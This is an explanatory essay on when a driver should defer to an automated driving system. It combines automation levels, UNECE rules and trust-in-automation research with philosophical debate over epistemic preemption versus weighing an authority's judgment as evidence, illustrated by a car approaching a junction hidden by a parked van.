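# How far a driver should trust an automated driving system

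## What the driver and the driving system each know

An automated driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car using data from cameras and other sensors. Some assist a driver who remains in charge, and others drive with nobody behind the wheel. In many cars a person can still step in, and must decide, often within seconds, whether to let the system continue. Engineers study this decision as a problem of trust in automation. Philosophers have long discussed the similar question of when a person should defer to someone who knows more.

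Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a junction where a side road joins from the right. The car has priority, and the system plans to hold its speed and go straight through. A parked van hides the mouth of the side road. The driver has used this road for years and something about the scene bothers her, perhaps a man on the pavement who has just turned his head towards whatever is behind the van. She can override the system by braking or leave it alone. In either case the system may be right or wrong, and she does not know which, so there are four possible outcomes.

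| | The driver lets the system continue | The driver overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The system was right** | Correct acceptance | Needless override |
| **The system was wrong** | Missed error | Needed override |

Here, "right" means that holding speed would have gone well, and "wrong" means that it would have led to a collision, a near miss or a traffic violation. A missed error can kill someone, whereas a needless override usually delays the car by a few seconds. Hard braking can, however, cause a rear-end collision.

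A driver often cannot tell a necessary override from an unnecessary one. If she brakes and a cyclist comes out from behind a van, she cannot tell whether the system would have braked half a second later. If no cyclist appears, the road may have been clear, or a cyclist may have stopped short out of sight. A driver who overrides often can therefore believe for years that every override was needed.

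### Who is driving, and where

How much of this choice belongs to the driver depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from 0 to 5, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE, an association of automotive engineers. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains the scale in plain language in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the person is still driving and has to monitor the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives within a limited area and the person just rides.

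The level describes the feature in use, so the same car may be at Level 3 on a motorway and at Level 2 in town an hour later. The level also describes a person's role, which she keeps even when she performs it badly. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control manages the speed is still responsible for watching the road.

Each feature also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which its makers built and tested it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. How much a driver can infer from being inside the domain depends on the level. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 and comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules.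 Under the regulation, only systems at Levels 3 to 5 can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected within their domain without the driver's help. A Level 2 system may fail to recognise some conditions, so the car can pass one of its limits without showing anything on the dashboard. The manufacturer must list any limits the system cannot detect and satisfy the approval authority that leaving them undetected is safe.

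The junction lies outside the domain of the best-known kind of Level 3 system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h and confines it to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, a physical barrier separates the two directions, and no traffic cuts across. The British approval authority calls these "motorway-type roads" in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (updated May 2026). So the doubt at the junction is mostly a Level 2 problem in a private car, where the driver is responsible, and would be a Level 4 problem in a driverless taxi. That division may shift. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements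 and a shared method for validating the vehicles.

### How long the driver has

A recommendation can be a warning, advice, or an action that the system is already taking and that the driver can allow or stop. Holding speed towards the junction is an action of this last kind. If the driver starts to have doubts 60 metres from the junction, a car travelling at 50 km/h will reach it in 4.3 seconds. Firm braking, at 5 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 19 metres, so to stop before the junction she must begin braking within three seconds, including the time she takes to move her foot to the pedal.

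A warning can leave the driver even less time. According to Racelogic's *Forward Collision Warning Testing (FCW)*, a manual page from a maker of test equipment, NHTSA wants a warning about a vehicle ahead to sound before the time to collision falls to 2.1 seconds. If the warning came at 2.1 seconds and the vehicle ahead were stationary, a driver at 50 km/h would have about 0.7 seconds before the same firm braking had to begin. In that time, the driver can do little except obey the warning or ignore it. SAE's levels don't cover warnings, because warnings do none of the driving, and a car at any level may give them.

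A driver has more time to respond to advice than to an action already under way. Under Regulation 171, a Level 2 system may propose a manoeuvre such as a lane change and ask the driver to confirm it. UNECE requires that she have enough time to do so, and if she does not answer, the car does not carry out the manoeuvre. At the junction, however, the car keeps going unless she acts. A driver who freezes in doubt therefore rejects advice but accepts an action under way, though her state of mind may be the same in both cases.

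At Level 3 the system can also hand the driving back by issuing a takeover request. Under Regulation 157 the request must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began unless something has failed severely. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance by the safety consultants Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites a 2015 study for the view that 8 to 10 seconds is enough to take over comfortably. A takeover request is easier than the junction in one important respect, because the car has detected that it needs her, whereas at the junction only her own doubt has prompted her.

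### What each has to go on

A person who drives 15,000 km a year for fifty years covers 750,000 km. Makers train driving systems on fleet recordings and simulated driving that together can cover many times that distance. The software also doesn't tire or look away, as every human driver sometimes does. Its sensors can cover the front, sides and rear at once, and UNECE allows a Level 2 system to carry out a manoeuvre only if the car can detect far enough in each relevant direction. At the junction, the system can measure the gap to the car behind while it tracks the man on the pavement, whereas the driver has to choose between checking the mirror and watching the man.

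The driver has a different sort of knowledge. She may know that drivers coming out of this side road often fail to give way, or that the school behind it lets out at half past three. She can also make sense of an unfamiliar scene, because she knows what people are usually trying to do. Bloomfield and colleagues observed that people are good at predicting what others will do from subtle patterns in their behaviour. They doubted that an automated vehicle could read a pedestrian's body language or foresee that a parked car was about to pull out. They were writing around 2020, and their doubts fit the systems of that time better than today's.

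The driver also knows what the trip is for. If her passenger is about to be sick, she has a good reason to stop before the junction even though the system is right about the traffic. She knows best where she wants to go and what she is willing to put up with on the way, and more training data about junctions would not change that.

The two kinds of knowledge may complement each other less than this suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues point out a selection effect in road testing. Safety drivers report the hazardous behaviour they notice, and engineers correct it, so the faults that remain tend to be ones that people find hard to notice. If the same is true of cars on sale, the system's errors will increasingly occur in situations where an ordinary driver has no advantage over it, and her doubts will more often be about things the system already handles well.

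### Why many cases do not settle this one

A system's record over millions of junctions is evidence of how well it handles junctions in general, but the driver is approaching a particular one. Suppose a system handles 9,999 of every 10,000 junctions correctly, and all its errors happen at the one junction in a thousand where something blocks the view of a side road. It then fails at one in ten of those junctions. The overall figure is accurate, but a driver who relied on it when a parked van was hiding a side road would badly underestimate the risk.

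An automated driving system is likely to make more errors in rare events, because its training set contains few examples of them. The driver has usually seen even fewer, but she can sometimes do better because she understands what is happening. She does not need a hundred earlier cases of a man waving both arms in the road to know that he wants her to stop.

Conditions also change after the makers collect their data. UNECE Regulation 157 lists roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck among the unplanned events that may force a Level 3 system to hand back control. A driver who passed a junction this morning may know about a trench there that is missing from the makers' data.

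Dirt can block the system's sensors, a knock can misalign them, and their range shrinks as parts age. Regulation 171 requires the system to detect and respond to failures such as blockage, so the driver is not the only safeguard against such failures. The van blocks both the driver's view and the system's. Her advantage over the system may be what she inferred from the man's turned head, but she may have misread it, and a driver can also feel uneasy after a bad night's sleep.

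### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 engineering review, *Trust in automation*, which later work still takes as its starting point, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will further her aims when she is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's recommendation stand. Lee and See place the two on a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

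A driver's trust in the system does not always determine whether she relies on it. She may distrust it but still rely on it because she cannot decide within three seconds whether to intervene, or she may trust it completely but brake for a sick passenger. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, mostly in education, office work and leisure. They conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should. A survey in which drivers say they trust their cars is therefore weak evidence of what they do at junctions.

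Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if the system is far worse in fog than in sunshine but the driver's trust barely changes. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function and moment rather than to the car as a whole. A driver can be right about her car's average reliability over a year and still trust it too much or too little at a given moment. She needs trust that matches the system's reliability in the situation in front of her, which is much harder to acquire.

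Lee and See also sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Most drivers have seen the system handle many junctions without incident but know very little about how it works. The operational design domain belongs to purpose, and a driver who does not know it may trust the system as much as she did on the motorway when she reaches a street where the makers never meant it to work unsupervised.

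In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and relying too little on it "disuse". Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. For disuse they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. UNECE warns that misuse in cars grows as the driving system improves, because the driver becomes more likely to assume that it always works and supervises it less.

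False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. If there is a real hazard at one junction in 10,000 and a warning sounds needlessly at one in 100, the driver hears about a hundred false warnings for every true one. She will learn to ignore them, which is reasonable when almost all of them are false.

A missed error in the table is not always misuse, nor is a needless override always disuse. Raees and Papangelis come close to treating them as such, since they define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions are convenient for experiments, but they count errors against the driver that nobody in her seat could have spotted. If the system is right 9,999 times in 10,000 and nothing in view distinguishes the exception, she may have relied on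 it sensibly and been unlucky. A driver who accepts everything from a very accurate system will also score well without ever telling a good recommendation from a bad one.

There are four main positions on what she should do at the junction. The first is that where the system is reliably the better judge, its judgment should replace hers, and she should keep her foot off the brake despite her doubt. The second is that the system's judgment is weighty evidence and her doubt is further evidence, so a strong enough doubt can outweigh it. The third is that the driver should have the final say, even when the system is the better judge of the road. The fourth is that she should not have to decide at all, and the car's makers should either build a system that can handle this junction without her or keep it from driving there.

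## The case for letting the system's judgment replace the driver's

Preemption is the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons on a question rather than add to them. At the junction, the driver would decide on the system's judgment alone, setting aside the van, the man's turned head and her own unease. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority in the 1980s, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) quotes her as saying that an authority's believing something "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it.

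The driver may still notice the van and feel uneasy, but she must not use what she sees or how she feels to decide whether the road is safe.

### The track-record argument

Raz imagines an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. All she knows about her adviser is that he makes the right decision more often than she does. Keren explains the reasoning in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. If the investor always follows the adviser, she makes mistakes as often as he does. If she sometimes prefers her own view when they disagree, she makes mistakes at her own, higher rate in those cases. Giving his advice more weight makes such cases rarer, but she matches his record only by giving her own view no weight. Zagzebski holds that the same is true of beliefs.

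Let *s* be the system's error rate, *d* the driver's, and *w* the share of junctions at which she acts on her own judgment. Her overall error rate is then (1 − *w*)*s* + *wd*. If *d* is larger than *s*, she makes more errors than the system would alone whenever *w* is above zero.

The formula uses average error rates, so it treats the junctions where the driver overrides the system as if they were like all the others. Raz's investor has to make the same assumption about her disagreements with her adviser, because she knows only his overall record and can't tell when he is more likely to be wrong. A driver may know more. If she overrides the system only where something hides a side road, its advantage over her at those junctions may be smaller than its overall record suggests, or absent.

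Keren points out that the argument also holds only if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. He thinks this is often true with shares. At the junction, however, a missed error is usually far worse than a needless override, so a driver who sometimes brakes unnecessarily may make more mistakes than the system and still do less harm.

His main objection is that belief differs from action. The investor must sell the shares or keep them, but someone considering whether a claim is true can also suspend judgment. An adviser is more likely to be wrong when his client independently disagrees with him, so a client who suspends judgment in some of those cases will hold fewer false beliefs than one who always copies him. The driver can suspend judgment too, but the car keeps moving meanwhile. She can also slow it to 30 km/h, which overrides the system without committing her to the belief that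 it is wrong.

Keren nevertheless accepts preemption and thinks only that it needs a better argument. He also denies that someone is an authority just because they are the better of two judges. In his example, Al is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to be, so Al has no good reason to believe something just because Sue does. Jäger likewise requires an authority to be substantially more reliable, and would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A driving system that was only slightly better than its driver would not count as an authority either.

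### Counting the same evidence twice

Grundmann's argument in *Preemptive Authority* starts from the point that an expert has probably already weighed the layperson's evidence. In his example, a pupil named Sara learns from her teacher that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too, and most probably took it into account before he reached his view. If Sara moves part of the way back towards common sense, she is correcting Einstein with evidence he has already weighed better than she can.

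Put in terms of the driver, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the driver adds evidence that the system has already weighed to the system's judgment, her own judgment will end up different from the system's.
2. A judgment that differs from the system's for this reason is most likely irrational, meaning that it fits the evidence less well.
3. So if she adds the evidence, her judgment will most likely be irrational.

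The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about the premises. The first premise is most plausible for degrees of confidence, since evidence with any weight should shift a person's confidence at least slightly. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that a layperson could give her own evidence some weight and the expert's word so much more that she still agrees with the expert. Hexsel, who defends a narrow version of preemption, replies that the layperson would then share the expert's belief but not his exact degree of confidence.

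This reply matters less in a car. If seeing the van raises the driver's estimate of the danger, but not enough to make her brake, the car does what it would have done anyway. She also cannot copy the system's degree of confidence, because she does not know it. She sees a car holding 50 km/h, which it might do whether the system put the chance of a cyclist emerging at one in 10,000 or one in a million.

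Grundmann supports the second premise by listing what can go wrong when a layperson reopens the question. The layperson may use evidence that the expert would recognise as false or irrelevant, weigh good evidence badly, or count the same evidence twice. For example, if the system has already raised its estimate of the danger because a van is hiding the side road, a driver who raises that estimate again because of the van is counting the van twice.

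Jäger doubts that double counting is always a mistake. When a layperson learns that an expert relied on the same reason as she did, she learns something new, and he sees no obvious problem with her counting this fact as well as the reason itself. That seems right when the two agree, since the expert's agreement suggests that her reason was a good one. It is less helpful to a driver who wants to use the van as a reason to depart from an estimate that already accounts for it.

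Grundmann uses the theory of defeaters to explain how one judgment can cancel a person's reasons and not just outweigh them. Defeaters are reasons that remove the support for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence did not support the conclusion in the first place. In his example, Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance no longer gives Fred any reason to think so. Looking again or asking other people to look does not help, however red the widgets appear. Fred could trust his eyes again only if he learned something from another source, for instance that his colleague had lied about the lamp.

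Grundmann holds that an expert's judgment likewise cancels the layperson's own reasons. If he is right, a driver's unease gives her no reason to brake, however strong it is. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) develops this view into a general account based on higher-order defeat, in which evidence about the quality of a person's reasoning undermines the conclusions she draws from it.

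The comparison with the lamp is imperfect because everything looks red under red light, so the appearance carries no information about the widgets, whereas the driver's unease may carry a good deal of information about the junction. Grundmann's argument gives her reason to think that the system has already used that information, but she should disregard it only to the extent that the system has done so.

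### When the argument applies

Grundmann therefore sets three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside his domain, or that the same evidence allows several equally rational answers. Grundmann thinks laypeople's dealings with experts typically meet all three conditions. This is plausible for a pupil and a physicist, but less so for a driver and an automated car.

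Two careful people with the same view of a parked van could reasonably estimate the risk of what is behind it somewhat differently, because the evidence is thin. This gives the driver little reason to prefer her own estimate, since showing that it is also reasonable does not show that the system's is wrong. Careful people who agree about the risk may still disagree about how much of it to accept to arrive sooner. That depends on what the driver wants, and the system has no special authority on that.

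The requirement that the expert stay within his domain fits driving systems well, because their makers specify one. A system built for motorways is not an authority on a street with parked vans, however good its motorway record. Even inside the domain, a driver can reasonably infer from her duty to supervise a Level 2 system that its makers do not consider it reliable enough to go unchecked. Grundmann accepts that weak evidence of expertise cancels a layperson's reasons only in part. His argument therefore applies better to a Level 3 car on a motorway or to a driverless taxi than to the private car at the junction.

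A system's decision can also depend on aims other than judging the road. If a maker tuned the software to avoid braking that passengers find unpleasant, a decision to hold speed would partly reflect the maker's view of comfort. The driver would have no reason to defer to the maker about her own comfort, but she could rarely tell from her seat how much that view had influenced the decision.

The condition about unshared evidence is the one that fails most easily on the road. Everybody shares Sara's experience of time, but much of what the driver knows is local and recent, such as when the school lets out or that there was a trench beyond the junction this morning. Jäger describes such an advantage as "purely positional". A person on the telephone from another part of the world can tell you that the sun is shining there without being an expert on the weather. Under Grundmann's condition, the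 driver's evidence still counts if she has a reason to believe that the system lacks it, even if she can't prove that it does.

Under this condition, she may use what she knows about the school, unless she has grounds to think that the system's map includes its hours, but she may not use the man's turned head if the cameras have a clear view of him, even though this is what worried her. The system has that evidence too, and on Grundmann's account the system, as the better judge, has already interpreted it.

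Preemption is hard to accept because a system can be much better than the driver at junctions overall and still be worse at reading a pedestrian's intentions. Grundmann defines expertise relative to a domain and a method, so a defender of preemption can reply that such a system is not an expert on pedestrians. But the driver would then have to know which parts of the scene the system interprets well, and she has about three seconds to decide.

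The driver also gets no explanation. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight that passed a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor got into his own plane without answering and took off, and Bocheński followed. He could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons and dismissed them or had never thought of them. A driver who sees only that her car is holding its speed cannot tell whether the system has considered her reasons either.

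### Judgments that look absurd

Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. If the doctor's judgment replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to refuse. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. In a passage that Grundmann quotes, Lackey objects that a patient with none of her own reasons left has no basis even for finding the advice crazy.

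Grundmann answers Lackey by distinguishing between having a reason and being entitled to use it. The patient still has her reasons, and they can make the advice feel absurd. But he also rejects Zagzebski's answer. If the patient's medical reasons have no weight, she isn't entitled to use them to dismiss the doctor, just as Fred can't use the redness of the widgets to show that there is no red lamp.

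Only reasons from outside the expert's domain can justify rejection, and Grundmann finds three main sources of them. The first is evidence about what other people think. The patient would have heard of such enormous prescriptions if doctors gave them, so her doctor is probably alone in his opinion. Laypeople can also outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time if 1,000 of them, each slightly more likely than not to get a sum right, independently reach the same answer. The second source is logic. A reader who knows no physics can still notice that a physicist has contradicted himself. The third is knowledge from other disciplines. A layperson who hears a forecast of raining potatoes can reject it using what she knows about potatoes and wind, without knowing any meteorology.

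These reasons will not always be available. Grundmann concedes that it could be rational to take the 4,000 pills in a community cut off from all other medical opinion. He accepts this because a feeling of absurdity is a poor guide to whether an expert is wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door, with no car behind it, and offers to let her switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, and the advice to switch sounds plainly wrong to most of them, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

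Lackey raises a further objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. In one of her cases, as Hexsel describes it, a doctor assaults a patient while assuring her that the procedure is standard practice. If his word cancels her own medical reasons, she seems bound to believe him. Hexsel replies that preemption applies only when a layperson finds out what the expert believes, and a patient whose doctor is lying has not done so. Similarly, if a car holds its speed because dirt has covered a camera, the system has not judged from the evidence that the road is clear, so the driver has no expert judgment to defer to. A driver who knows that the camera is dirty can use this fact without relying on her own view of the road.

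Suppose the car accelerates towards what looks like a brick wall. Telling a wall from an open road is central to what a driving system does, so on a strict reading the driver may not use the fact that she sees a wall. She would need some other reason to doubt the system, such as all the cars ahead turning left, or the dashboard map showing a left turn while her car heads straight on. Physics is less useful here than it was with the potatoes, because she can use it to predict what happens to a car that hits a wall but not to determine whether this is a wall. If she found no other reason, she would have to believe that the way was clear.

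Grundmann can avoid this result because he defines an expert's domain by method rather than subject. An astronomer predicts a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but is no better at seeing the comet once it is in the night sky. Grundmann suggests that a calculator surpasses people at hard sums but perhaps not at 2 + 2, so someone whose calculator shows 5 may trust her own arithmetic. A driver with good eyesight can see a wall in daylight about as well as a camera can, so the system has no authority over her on whether a wall is there, and she may brake.

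Jäger finds a version of this reply odd. If an astronomer loses his authority when a layperson sees no comet, he should also lose it when she sees one, even though that confirms his prediction. It is hard for a driver to know when a question is easy enough to settle by looking. A bank of steam can look solid, and a driver who mistakes it for a wall may feel as certain as one who sees a real wall.

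Lackey has suggested following an expert unless one is sure the expert is wrong. Hexsel, drawing on Grundmann, replies that laypeople are often sure and mistaken, and that their certainty often comes from ignorance of the subject. This is persuasive about medicine but less so about recognising walls, which drivers have done all their lives. Only observation can show how often drivers who feel sure are right.

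The high stakes may also justify braking. Grundmann considers the suggestion that a patient whose life is at risk needs stronger grounds for following a prescription than for believing it is correct. He notes that this would apply equally to sensible and absurd prescriptions. In the car, this means the driver can believe the system is probably right and still brake, because she will die if it is wrong. Preemption about belief therefore does not settle what she should do. But without some limit, the same reasoning would justify braking for every parked van.

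### Preemption applied to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the view to machines and calls it "AI Preemptionism". On this view, a user who recognises an AI system as an authority in some domain should let its output replace her own reasons for or against a claim. Lange defines an authority as a system that is reliably better placed than its user to get the answer right, whether or not it has beliefs.

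Some philosophers object to calling a machine an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, against those who think that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises the philosopher Hauswald's opposing argument that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because its users face the same gap in knowledge and the same opacity as they do with human experts. Grundmann's argument does not depend on who is right, because he defines an expert by greater reliability, given a method and the relevant input, and a driving system can have that without understanding anything.

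Lange explains that preemption looks even more attractive for AI than for human experts because some systems are extremely accurate in narrow domains, avoid some human biases, and give more consistent answers. They can also improve much faster than a person, who needs many years to build expertise. Lange adds that AI operates without social or economic pressure, which may reduce conflicts of interest. Most of this applies to driving systems, but the claim about economic pressure is doubtful, since a company that wants to sell cars or taxi rides decides how cautiously its software drives.

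A system's very good record can also hide the cases where preemption does not apply. Lange warns that users who have seen an AI system succeed many times may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, even when it has not. A human expert may hesitate or show doubt when a case is beyond his competence, but AI output often gives no such warning. The car approaches the junction at the same steady 50 km/h whether the system has allowed for the children leaving school or has no record of the school. Partly for this reason, Lange rejects AI Preemptionism and argues that users should weigh a system's output together with their own evidence.

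## The case for weighing the system's judgment against the driver's own evidence

On the total evidence view, an authority's judgment is one weighty reason among all those a person has. The driver approaching the junction may therefore use everything she knows, including the system's good record, the parked van, the man's turned head and the time the school lets out. Her other reasons still count, although the system's judgment will usually outweigh them.

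Lange names Dougherty, Jäger, Lackey and Dormandy as philosophers who take this view of human experts. Jäger calls some opponents of preemption, including Lackey, uncompromising because they think it is never right to set one's own reasons aside. Jäger and other moderates would sometimes allow it, for instance when a person is clueless about the question and knows that the authority is highly reliable. A moderate could accept preemption for a passenger who has never learned to drive but reject it for a driver who has driven the road for years.

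### Experts as advisers

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, proposes that people treat experts as advisers, and gives the expert witness as an example. Jurors often hear experts for both sides and must reach a verdict on all the evidence, so nobody tells them that one expert's word replaces everything else they have heard.

Lackey also expects an expert to be able to answer questions. In one of her cases, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda knows this only because a competent colleague passed on the diagnosis, without any details of the tests. Lackey thinks Matilda should not simply assert it, because she could not respond if the patient challenged her. By this standard, a car that holds its speed is a poor adviser, however reliable it is, because the driver cannot question it in three seconds and has to rely on its record.

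Lackey considers the objection that many laypeople cannot assess expert advice at all. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue, for example, may not know how to judge the answer. Lackey replies that this person can still have good evidence that the scientist is reliable, and that this evidence may be strong enough to nearly settle the matter. Relying heavily on an expert can therefore be a way of weighing evidence. A driver who lets the car continue at a thousand junctions in a row may have weighed her evidence each time and found that it favoured the system.

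Much of the disagreement is about the track-record argument. Zagzebski supports it with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of trials, and if their guesses are unrelated to the sequence, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that people should follow an authority every time, just as the rats always predict green.

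A person who gave the authority's word enough weight, as Lackey proposes, would do as well as the rats without discarding any reasons. Lackey thinks such a person could even do better by departing from the authority when she knows it is wrong or finds its judgment highly doubtful. Hexsel objects that laypeople can rarely know that an expert is wrong, since learning what the expert believes would undermine most of their claims to knowledge. This objection is plausible for a patient who disagrees with her doctor about a diagnosis, but much less so for a driver who saw a trench beyond the junction this morning.

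People in the experiment have no evidence about which flash will be red, so they have no basis for departing from green. Raz assumes in his version of the argument that no other relevant information is available. A driver who knows about the trench has other information, and the argument gives her no reason to ignore it.

### What the driver loses by discarding her reasons

Jäger points out that authorities are neither omniscient nor infallible, so a layperson may have a good reason that the authority lacks. Preemption as Grundmann defends it allows for this, because it lets the layperson still use evidence that the authority doesn't share. Lackey also worries that people who get used to relying on an authority alone have no need to look for their own evidence or to think about the evidence they already have. If they later find that the authority was unreliable, they have little else to judge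 by.

A driver who does not intend to use what she sees of the side road has little reason to look at it. She may then miss the trench, the mud on the camera or the car's drift towards the kerb. Grundmann would let her use some of this evidence, but she will have it only if she has kept looking.

Lackey also argues that preemption protects corrupt authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may honestly judge that following the group's leaders is her best way to reach the truth, because the group taught her how to judge. Jäger replies that the objection fails if an authority must actually be better placed than the layperson, because such leaders would then not count as authorities. This defends the definition of an authority, but the follower still cannot tell that her leaders are frauds.

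A driver may have learned what the system can do from the maker's advertising, and she may check its work on a screen that displays the system's own picture of the road. If the system has missed a cyclist, the screen won't show the cyclist either, but she can still look through the windscreen.

*Expertise and Authority* (2019) rejects Lackey's alternative and defends a version of the authority view designed to avoid her criticisms. *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices* (Leonard 2025) raises a new problem for preemption. It starts from the observation that hearing something from an authority seems better than hearing it from anyone else. Defenders of preemption say this is because authorities supply a different kind of reason, but on the total evidence view, authorities can simply supply stronger evidence.

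### Can a machine be an authority?

Lange calls an AI system an artificial epistemic authority if it fills the role for its user that a human authority would. Following Jäger, Lange takes this to mean that the user correctly believes the system can help her reach the truth in some domain, because it is in a much better position there than she is. The term comes from a 2025 article by Hauswald, who argues that AI systems can fill this role. Jäger counts Hauswald among the uncompromising opponents of preemption, which means letting an authority's judgment replace one's own, so a person can call a machine an authority without accepting preemption.

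Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. The same is true of driving software, since only its maker or the driver can answer for a crash. This is a good reason not to treat the software as a colleague, but it has little bearing on how far the driver should believe that the road is clear. A thermometer's reading is evidence even though the thermometer cannot take responsibility either. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, instead models AI systems as testifiers.

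Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when to stop deferring to it. The last requirement would be hard for many Level 2 cars to meet, because they can exceed some of their limits without giving the driver any sign.

A system's judgment may still deserve some weight even if the system doesn't qualify as a trusted source. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange agrees with earlier critics that a therapy chatbot cannot meet the conditions for being trusted as a source of knowledge, but argues that its output can still give patients a reason for belief, in proportion to its demonstrated reliability. The same approach suits a Level 2 car, which is often right but needs the driver's supervision.

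Lange expects people to defer uncritically to machines more readily than to human experts, which he attributes to an "AI infallibility bias". He points to the software's lack of visible hesitation and its opaque reasoning. A passenger can work out roughly what her chauffeur is thinking because she knows what drivers look for, but she cannot do this with software that gives no reasons. If she also drops her own reasons, Lange argues, she is left with a conclusion and no understanding of what supports it. Lange is predicting what users are likely to do, and he does not test this on drivers.

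### Lange's four conditions

Lange defines deference to an artificial authority as treating its output as a contributory reason, which the user combines with her own reasons. He turns this into a rule that the user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds.

**Domain mismatch** means that the system is operating in conditions it wasn't validated for. Suppose the makers tested a lane-keeping feature only on roads free of snow, and snow begins to cover the markings. The driver should stop deferring to the system even if the car is still holding its lane perfectly, because its record comes only from snow-free roads.

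**Reliability undermining** is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. Suppose the car has braked hard under the same railway bridge on six of the last eight mornings, with nothing in the way. The driver now has reason to question its braking there, but not its ability to detect cyclists elsewhere. She should still look before she presses the accelerator, because there may be a broken-down car under the bridge on the ninth morning.

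**Conflicting authority** means that a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with the driving system. For example, a police officer may raise a hand to stop the car at a green light while the system drives on. The officer probably knows something about the junction that the system does not. The driver must also stop because the officer is entitled to give the order, even if she thinks the road is clear. Jäger similarly distinguishes authority over belief from authority over action, and notes that a fire chief has authority over action because she knows more about fires.

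A conflict between two systems would be a purer test, for example if the car's collision warning sounded while its driving software held speed. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip reports the philosopher Huemer's view that laypeople should suspend judgment when experts disagree, because a question that divides experts is probably too hard for laypeople. In a car, the nearest thing to suspending judgment is slowing down. The driver should be only slightly reassured if another car of the same model has just passed the van at full speed. Worsnip cites Goldman's point that a source that merely repeats another adds no evidence, and two copies of the same software may well make the same mistake.

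**Novel evidence** is an independent reason that the authority plausibly did not consider, such as the driver's knowledge that the school is about to let out. Lange suggests that a user with such evidence either ask the system for an updated assessment or weigh the evidence against the system's conclusion herself. Most drivers cannot tell their cars about a school's timetable, so this driver would have to weigh it herself.

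### Whether a driver can do this in time

The driver has three seconds or less at the junction, which is too short for anyone to work through four conditions, but she can settle most of them earlier. She can notice the snow as it begins to fall, she knows about the bridge from previous mornings, and she can think about the school before she leaves home. If she sees the officer from 100 metres away, she has about seven seconds before she reaches him. A driver who always slows to 30 km/h at this junction around half past three has weighed the evidence before she arrives.

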